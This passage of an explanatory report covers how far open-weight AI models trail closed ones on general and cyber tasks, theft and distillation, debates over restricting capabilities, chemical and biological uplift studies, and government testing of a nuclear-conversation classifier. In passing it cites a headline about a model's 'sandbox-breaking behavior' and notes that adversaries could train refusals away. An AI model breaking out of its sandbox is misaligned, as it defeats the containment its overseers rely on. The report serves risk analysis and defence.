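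Their test for catching up was lenient. Benchmark scores are uncertain, so they recalculated the index on many random resamples of the data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5 per cent of the time. When they required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the gap grew to six months.

They also gave two reasons why the true gap may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Companies also hold back some of their most capable models, which then have no public score. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. However, it also said that researchers often run open models through outside hosting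 companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should and the gap look longer than it is.

A model's score on general tests is an uncertain guide to its skill at attacking computers. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from the level of a data analyst with little knowledge of security to that of an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as a closed model released five months before it.

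On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. The institute's headline range of four to seven months comes from these results. V4-Pro did worse, falling below a model that was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier, so its lag on long attacks was probably greater than the range suggests. The institute treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had few networks to test on. It also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, and thought it had slightly underestimated them as a result.

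Other researchers have made simpler comparisons. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and counted back from each open model's release to the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted how many days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) looked at hacking alone, using a version of Epoch's index built from cyber tests.

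| Source | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 with the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

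It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's new estimate of the cyber gap is lower than the six to ten months it had found for open models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch's later cyber estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range. Older general estimates are hard to compare with recent ones. The Centre for Future Generations cited a 2024 estimate from Epoch of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025, Epoch calculated an average of three months for a period starting in January 2023. Because that period overlaps with the years behind the older estimate, at least some of the apparent fall must come from the change of method.

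When the frontier is moving quickly, a short lag can also leave a model far less capable than the best ones. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a closed model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

Progress at the frontier is uneven as well. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute said it could not predict from its lag figures whether open models would repeat them. With a constant lag of four to seven months, open models would have reached that level between August and November. Lee and Barry estimate that GLM-5.3 is at about the frontier of March or April, but their estimate is too rough to show whether it had made the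 same jump.

A test in November found a fairly small difference in skill between a restricted OpenAI model and an open DeepSeek model. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relayed a WIRED report on the test, which the company Vals ran on two simulated corporate networks. The OpenAI model achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives and the DeepSeek model 73 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's. The OpenAI model completed 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and the DeepSeek model completed 21. Two scenarios are too few for a general estimate, but the test shows that an open model could also do this kind of work.

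Open models are also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. With $10,000, an attacker could pay for about 118 attempts with Claude or 8,400 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is worse at hacking, but an attacker with many possible targets may need only a few successes. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro has some chance of succeeding.

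### Theft and copying

These lags mostly reflect how long other developers take to build and release a comparable model. Some actors can get the capability without doing all of that work.

Theft gives an adversary the capability immediately, and a leak can spread it further. Bernardi and colleagues cite Llama, a Meta model that appeared online one week after the company began offering it to researchers on request. A state that steals a model is more likely to keep the theft secret. The window would then still appear to the public to last several months, even though that adversary would have had the capability since the day of the theft.

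*Distillation* is a way to copy a model's skills from its outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The developer never sees the stronger model's parameters and may need only a customer account. The copy is often worse than the original, but distillation can save much of the work of discovering how to teach the skill.

Distillation and theft can shorten the warning time defenders get. Suppose a company first demonstrates a capability on 1 January and evaluators recognise the threat on 1 February. If independent developers catch up on 1 August, defenders have six months. If the company starts selling access on 1 March and a rival takes three months to distil the capability into an open-weight model, defenders have only four months, until 1 June. If a foreign state steals the model on 15 January, it has the capability about two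 weeks before evaluators recognise the threat.

A company can prevent customers from distilling a model by not selling access to it. Refusals may also help. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. A copier may be unable to collect many examples of attacks from models that refuse to write them.

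Developers of open models can also create a short delay. Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but not to complete the three-month patching effort in the earlier illustration.

Toner warned that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no window, because the first demonstration would take place on a model that everyone has. The Naptime project's results with GPT-4 Turbo show how large such a gain can be. Evaluators can prepare by retesting old open models whenever better tools appear.

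### Restricting a capability or preparing for it

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed holding the window open indefinitely through *nonproliferation*, a strategy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of malicious hands. Schmidt also co-wrote the Hoover proposal. By Toner's account, the nonproliferation strategy consists of tracking advanced chips to restrict their spread, protecting model parameters from theft, and adding safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers.

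The argument for restriction is strongest when a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people and no defence will be ready. Some terrorists would attempt such an attack, and society cannot adapt by trial and error to a disaster of that size. If attackers can design new pathogens faster than anyone can develop treatments, extra warning will not be enough, and restriction may be the only policy with much chance of working.

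Toner accepted most of this reasoning, including the possibility of a catastrophic attack, but she objected that a permanent restriction would fail and damage freedom. As the cost of a given capability falls, the authorities would have to control ordinary computers as well as large data centres.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a related argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calling nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons have been expensive, but inspectors can at least look for enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent material, and its basic techniques are public. If a government relied on restriction, the discovery of a much cheaper way to train models could make it fail suddenly, and society would be unprepared. To prevent this, the government would have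 to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps control the movement of researchers.

Kapoor and Narayanan preferred *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main precedent is software that finds flaws automatically, which has been far better than unaided people for years and which anyone can download. Defenders have benefited because they know their own systems and have more access to them than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that for a time a 15-year-old could bring down major shopping websites.

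This precedent is encouraging for large software companies, which have engineers to run the tools and can send out updates, but much less so for small hospitals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quoted Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Kapoor and Narayanan also listed hospitals among the institutions at real risk, along with schools, power grids and small government agencies. They recommended public investment in testing and protecting these institutions, but conceded that this needs many parts of government to work well together, which the US federal government has not been good at.

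Bernardi and colleagues proposed adaptation as a complement to controls on AI and divided it by when it takes effect. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use more difficult or less attractive, *defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy* reduces the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could include international agreements that make it easier to prosecute attackers. Defence could include AI tools that protect the grid's computers, and remedy could include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

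The warning-time formula should not be treated as all or nothing, because some remedies help before they are complete. A country that has stocked half the spare transformers it wanted when the capability spreads is still better off than one that has none, and it can keep adding more. The formula fits best when an unfinished defence gives little protection, as with a vaccine that has not yet passed its trials.

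The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Toner supported limited delays and found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, wanted to hold back open releases by only a year or two. Kapoor and Narayanan thought modest interventions, such as voluntary tests before release, might give defenders more time. They doubted that restriction could gain more than a few months, and the measured lags are mostly consistent with that. The two sides still disagree about whether a longer delay is achievable and whether society can adapt in time to meet the worst threats.

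A few months of delay would matter most for defences that would otherwise just miss the deadline. If defenders have six months' warning and a restriction gives them six more, a nine-month project to secure hospital networks would be ready in time. A three-month patching effort would have finished anyway, and a two-year biodefence programme would still be a year short. Officials therefore need to estimate how long each defence will take, as well as test what the model can do, to judge where a delay is worthwhile.

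## Chemical and biological weapons: measuring how much AI helps an attacker

### A drug-design model with its aim reversed

In 2021 the organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new medicines, to speak about how someone might misuse its technology. The company had software that proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. To prepare the talk, its scientists made the software favour toxic molecules instead. The run took under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software produced 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. They included a known chemical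 weapon and some new ones that looked even more toxic.

Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and three colleagues published a short paper on the experiment in March 2022. They wrote that they had spent decades using computers to improve human health, and that misuse had never occurred to them before the invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the reversed run was no different from work the company had done before.

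This is a small example of the method that Zelikow and colleagues later proposed for governments. The company's scientists found the danger only when they asked what an enemy would want, and then it took them less than a day. Tests of the software in normal use would have shown a tool that steers away from poisons. A government that tests only the leading general-purpose models could miss other specialised tools like this one.

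The experiment produced only a list of molecules. Nobody made any of them, so even their toxicity was a prediction. The experiment also didn't test whether an attacker could make one, survive handling it and deliver it to the victims. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022), a published reply, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because the world already has enough of the old kind. The reply is probably right about most terrorist groups, whose main difficulties are production and delivery. A state with a chemical industry has less trouble with both. It might also have more use for a new compound, because governments control dangerous chemicals partly through lists of known ones.

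Urbina and colleagues worried that companies that make chemicals to order faced few if any checks. They recommended offering such models through an online interface, which gives developers more control over how people use them. They also wanted a hotline for reporting anyone who seemed to be developing toxic molecules for purposes other than medicine.

### Question sets in virology and chemistry

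Evaluators of general-purpose models want to know whether AI brings a person any closer to a working weapon, which the drug-design experiment could not show. Most begin with question sets, which provide the weakest evidence of uplift.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Human experts answered 21.1 per cent of the other 107 correctly.

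Because the expert score is so low, a model can beat the experts and still be wrong most of the time. A model that answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly would score more than twice as high as the experts, but someone who followed its advice without question would go wrong more often than not. According to CSIS, UK AISI reported in 2025 that leading models had already overtaken experts on a variety of biology and chemistry tests, including some on troubleshooting.

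Many biology tests have since become too easy to be useful. In a study for RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analysed them with item response theory. This statistical method, familiar from school examinations, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form,

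probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model therefore has a 50 per cent chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability, and improving by one point raises that chance by about 23 percentage points. On a question three points below its ability, it is already right about 95 per cent of the time, so the same improvement adds only about 3 percentage points. Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, but some harder ones still distinguished between the models. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk. The average score across all questions could therefore rise only slightly while performance on the most worrying ones improved substantially.

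In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published DualChem, a newer chemistry test it developed with the US government's CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Existing tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem uses realistic questions that could have either a good or a bad purpose, which is probably closer to what a careful attacker would ask.

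Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They were generally right about half the time, and the best was right about 67 per cent of the time. That difference may matter more than it seems to. Suppose a project requires ten correct answers in a row and errors are independent. A model that is right half the time would get all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, and one that is right 67 per cent of the time would do so about once in 55. A score one third higher would therefore make success about nineteen times as likely. In practice, the gap would be smaller because people can check answers and try again.

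Scale also looked at whether the models would answer. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this. The finding is useful for companies that sell chatbots, but less important for assessing an enemy with its own copy of a model, who could train the refusals away.

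Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a chatbot. DualChem cannot measure that directly, because it is a set of questions for models, with no novices and no comparison with a search engine. It does have the advantage that developers cannot train their models on the questions, which Scale keeps private. The test did not appear until twenty months after Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025.

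### Planning with and without a chatbot

The best-known early attempt to measure uplift directly was a planning exercise by RAND, which published its final results in January 2024. Walsh (2024) described the design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Fifteen groups of three people played attackers, each planning one of four biological attack scenarios. All of them could use the internet. In each scenario, one group also had a chatbot, and another had a different chatbot.

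RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. According to a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, all the plans scored between "untenable" and "problematic". It is reassuring that those chatbots evidently could not turn a small group into competent planners within the exercise. But a smaller benefit is hard to detect when every group fails, with or without AI. The comparison also involved so few groups that one unusually able member could have changed the result, and RAND acknowledged that its method was sensitive to who was in each group.

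RAND said that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this overstated RAND's findings, because the exercise tested only planning. The result is now out of date even for planning. In the later study of written protocols that CSIS cites, people with a frontier model did far better than people with only the internet.

A protocol is only a document, so some researchers had already begun testing how AI helps with laboratory work. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reported that scientists at Los Alamos had been testing since July 2024 how well OpenAI's GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks, such as keeping cells alive.

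### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

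The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters for dangerous questions switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using chatbots before they were randomly assigned to groups.

The five tasks imitated the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two tested basic measuring skills. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them a list of materials that included irrelevant ones. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked. The researchers registered their main question in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

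| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the main question, whether AI helped novices complete the core tasks, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. The result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

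The rest of the data showed signs of a modest benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells and finished that task about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among those who attended regularly. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

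Because so few people had finished the core tasks, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 novices would succeed without AI, about 28 would succeed with it, with a plausible range of 15 to 52. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all was about 86 per cent. The researchers had not originally planned this analysis, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main result would have had with more successes.

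Participants' experiences suggest why the benefit was small. The chatbots gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested its first materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in chatbots, while the other group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

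### Why the null result leaves the question open

The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of people without AI would complete the core tasks, and 40.4 per cent of people with it. Outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough standard calculation, it would have needed about 600 participants for an 80 per cent chance.

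The trial also tested only novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may benefit more from the same model, because they can recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. Some participants may not have used the models well, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a chatbot. But more use might not have helped, since the people who used the chatbots most did no better at growing cells.

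Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. A novice working alone would probably do worse than the participants, with or without AI.

The results were also out of date when they appeared. The first models in the trial were current in June 2025, and the paper came out almost eight months later, on 18 February 2026. In general and cyber tests, open-weight models have mostly trailed the frontier by four to seven months, though the lag in biology may be different. If it is similar, an alarming result would have given no warning, because the capability would already have been widely available. Hong and colleagues advised against treating their estimate as the worst case for frontier models.

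Evaluators could avoid some of this delay by focusing on intermediate steps. The trial produced nine successes on the core tasks, but it also showed how far each of 153 people got, which gives much more information from the same eight weeks. A government could keep a laboratory and a standard set of tasks ready, repeat the trial with each new generation of models, and publish the first results within weeks. It would still need to recruit enough people each time, and the trials would be expensive.

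### What the developers conclude

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without a perfect trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main limit on developing new weapons.

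In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it fell short of CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model in July. In September it reached the same judgment on Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty". These judgments may not all use quite the same standard, because Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records a change to the threshold for new weapons.

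OpenAI has a comparable "High" rating for biology and chemistry, which it first applied in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and run programs by itself. OpenAI said in the product's safety report, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help an attacker. It applied the rating and the accompanying stronger safeguards as a precaution.

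These ratings are consistent with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues tested older models and looked for evidence that AI had an effect. The companies also have to consider whether they can rule out a dangerous effect, and the trial's intervals were too wide for a cautious company to do so. A government should therefore read a CB-1 or "High" rating as a decision to take precautions, not as an estimate of how many more people could make a weapon.

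The CB-2 verdicts are harder for outsiders to accept because Anthropic is judging its own product. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that, as far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated CB-2 test in May 2026, with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more tests with human participants and commission independent assessments of the risk.

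CB-2 is probably the more important threshold for a government worried about hostile states, which already employ trained scientists. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 that shows what such scientists can do with specialised AI. Researchers used models trained on genetic data to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. This required expert staff, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the approach offers little to a novice, but a state laboratory may have most of what it needs to do similar work.

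In September 2026, Anthropic also reported five cases of scientists using its general-purpose models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The company banned the accounts but could not say that the scientists intended harm, since similar research can lead to vaccines. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* adds that in one case Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. None of the five cases involved the company's newest models. Anthropic said that some of its older models had been too weak to help a skilled user much with dangerous biology, but that this was no longer true.

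Anthropic's precautions also restrict legitimate researchers. In November 2026 it released one new model in two versions, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for approved users. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and pass the request to the older Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Researchers can apply for access to Mythos. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. UK AISI and other outside groups tested the underlying model before release.

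### How long the defences take

Screening DNA orders is one of the more direct defences. A company that makes DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous, which may stop someone from turning a digital design into a physical virus. Government screening rules can take a long time to update. CSIS reports that the US health department issued a screening framework in 2023 and that a revised version was due in August 2025. The revision was still unfinished about a year later. CSIS also wants the framework to cover both public and private laboratories. An equivalent policy for chemicals would apply to companies that make molecules to order.

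Developing a new medicine usually takes around 15 years, from choosing a disease to selling a drug, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications in Drug Discovery and Drug Delivery*. AI can speed up the early part, and *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine* describes a case in which it identified a possible new antibiotic within weeks. But developers still have to test a candidate on animals and people and then manufacture it. If AI cut a four-year search to a few weeks, a 15-year project would still take about 11 years.

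Vaccine developers can move faster in an emergency. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The developers had large amounts of public money and years of earlier research on related viruses, and they knew which virus they were trying to stop. Even if an uplift trial showed that a new model doubles novices' success in the laboratory, governments and vaccine developers would still not know which pathogen an attacker would choose.

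This makes general defences the best response to most early warnings. CSIS recommends investing in disease surveillance that uses AI, in vaccines and treatments that developers can adapt quickly, and in the capacity to manufacture them. A government can start all of this without knowing what the attack will be.

It can also begin them before the strongest evidence is available. Suppose expanding disease monitoring takes two years. If officials wait eight months for a laboratory trial, the new system will be ready 32 months after the model appeared. If they act after one month, based on a high score on a question set, it will be ready after 25 months. They could save the slower trials for decisions where a false alarm would do more harm, such as whether to restrict a model that thousands of biologists use.

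## Nuclear weapons: testing models with secret knowledge

Companies, universities and research groups ran most of the biological tests, with outside experts writing the questions and judging the results. They could not do the same for nuclear weapons, because many of the correct answers are secret by law. A government agency therefore ran the best-documented nuclear test of a frontier model. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024.

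### Why a company cannot mark the answers

Under the usual reading of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about how to design or make a nuclear weapon is secret from the moment anyone produces it until the government declassifies it. The basic science is public, though. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, an extract from a WIRED article, notes that this science is 80 years old and calls the manufacture of such weapons "both a precise science and a solved problem". Much of the information about America's most advanced weapons is still Top Secret.

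An AI company can check whether its model explains nuclear fission correctly. But suppose a tester asks three times how to overcome a particular difficulty in building a weapon, and the model gives a different answer each time. The company's staff cannot tell which answer, if any, is right, though a weapons designer might see it at once.

The company would also struggle to write the questions. A good question concerns a step where a bomb-maker is likely to go wrong, so a list of good questions would itself help a bomb-maker.

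Without the government's help, a company has to guess how strict to be. It may block so much that its model refuses to help with a nuclear engineering course, or so little that the model helps someone build a weapon, possibly without the company ever finding out.

### Testing Claude on a secret network

Anthropic installed its model in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA staff could test it without exposing their questions or its answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the agency had since tested successive Claude models and given the company feedback.

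The work began six months before President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 ordered the Energy Department to develop tests of AI models for nuclear risks. Customers had been able to use Claude 3 Sonnet since March 2024, so the first tests came too late to identify that model's risks before its release.

The agency then had to decide what it could tell Anthropic. Detailed feedback would help most in fixing a model, but it could reveal secrets. If an official says whether each of the model's answers is right, someone without a clearance can gradually work out the truth. In principle, ten yes-or-no verdicts are enough to pick one design out of 1,024.

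The NNSA's solution was to describe suspicious conversations instead of correct answers. After about a year of testing, it gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it and use it to build defences.

### From a list of indicators to a classifier

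Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, published in August 2025, describes how the company turned the list into a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. The company compared it to an email spam filter.

To test a classifier, developers need conversations whose correct labels they already know. Because Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations and the NNSA could not share secret material, they used artificial examples. Anthropic took sample prompts from the NNSA and generated more from them, some worrying and some harmless, for a total of more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

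| Result on artificial conversations | Rate |
|---|---|
| Worrying conversations that the classifier caught | 94.8% |
| Harmless conversations that it wrongly flagged | 0% |
| All conversations that it labelled correctly | 96.2% |

If the classifier made no mistakes on harmless conversations, about 73 per cent of the test set must have been worrying, because the conversations it missed made up 5.2 per cent of the worrying ones and 3.8 per cent of the whole set. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 worrying conversations, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

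Eighty harmless conversations are too few to measure the false alarm rate precisely. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of such conversations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of judging all 80 correctly, so the result is consistent with any rate from zero to nearly 4 per cent. The real rate could be higher still if Anthropic measured it on the same examples it had used to adjust the classifier, or if real conversations are harder to judge than artificial ones.

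Even a low rate of false alarms matters because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose people have 100,000 harmless conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones. A classifier that catches 94.8 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones would produce about nine correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

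### What happened in live use

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was already running the classifier on what Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) called a limited amount of Claude's traffic.

The classifier produced false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together and so has more context for judging each one. This is a sensible way to detect rare dangers, since the classifier can be quick and over-sensitive if a more careful tool reviews its alarms.

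The classifier also caught some worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were trying to provoke the model and did not know the classifier was running. This tested it more fairly than the artificial examples did, because the testers had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind. But professional testers may phrase things more obviously than a careful engineer in a foreign weapons programme would. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in live use, but it published no error rates for real conversations and reported no case of catching an actual bomb-maker.

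The company said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The forum now has a group working on nuclear risks, described in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. It publishes material only after expert review, partly because publicity can alert attackers to ideas they might not have considered.

### A political quarrel interrupts the partnership

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Agencies that already relied on it had six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

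The order put the nuclear work in doubt. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. It is unclear how that review ended or whether the agency still tests Claude.

Stopping the tests would make little sense on security grounds. The dispute was about what the American military could do with Claude, and a foreign weapons programme could misuse the model whether or not the Pentagon was a customer. Anthropic could keep running the classifier by itself, but nobody would tell it when the indicators needed to change.

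### The TRAINS taskforce

The NNSA's arrangement covered one company and one kind of weapon. On 20 November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with a much broader remit. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's subjects as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among others.

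The institute chaired the taskforce. The first members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. This gives a civilian institute access to people who can grade secret answers, and saves each agency from negotiating separately with every AI company.

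TRAINS continued after the change of president and after the institute was first renamed. In May 2026 NIST said that TRAINS had grown to include participants from more than ten agencies. The same month, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across government could take part in the testing and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS. Developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none.

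TRAINS's position has been less certain since June 2026. Trump rescinded the memorandum that had prompted the taskforce's creation. White House officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments and to take down the May announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. But CAISI kept testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies, which is the taskforce's main purpose, so TRAINS probably still operates. The latest firm evidence is NIST's statements from May.

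### Whether to believe a secret result

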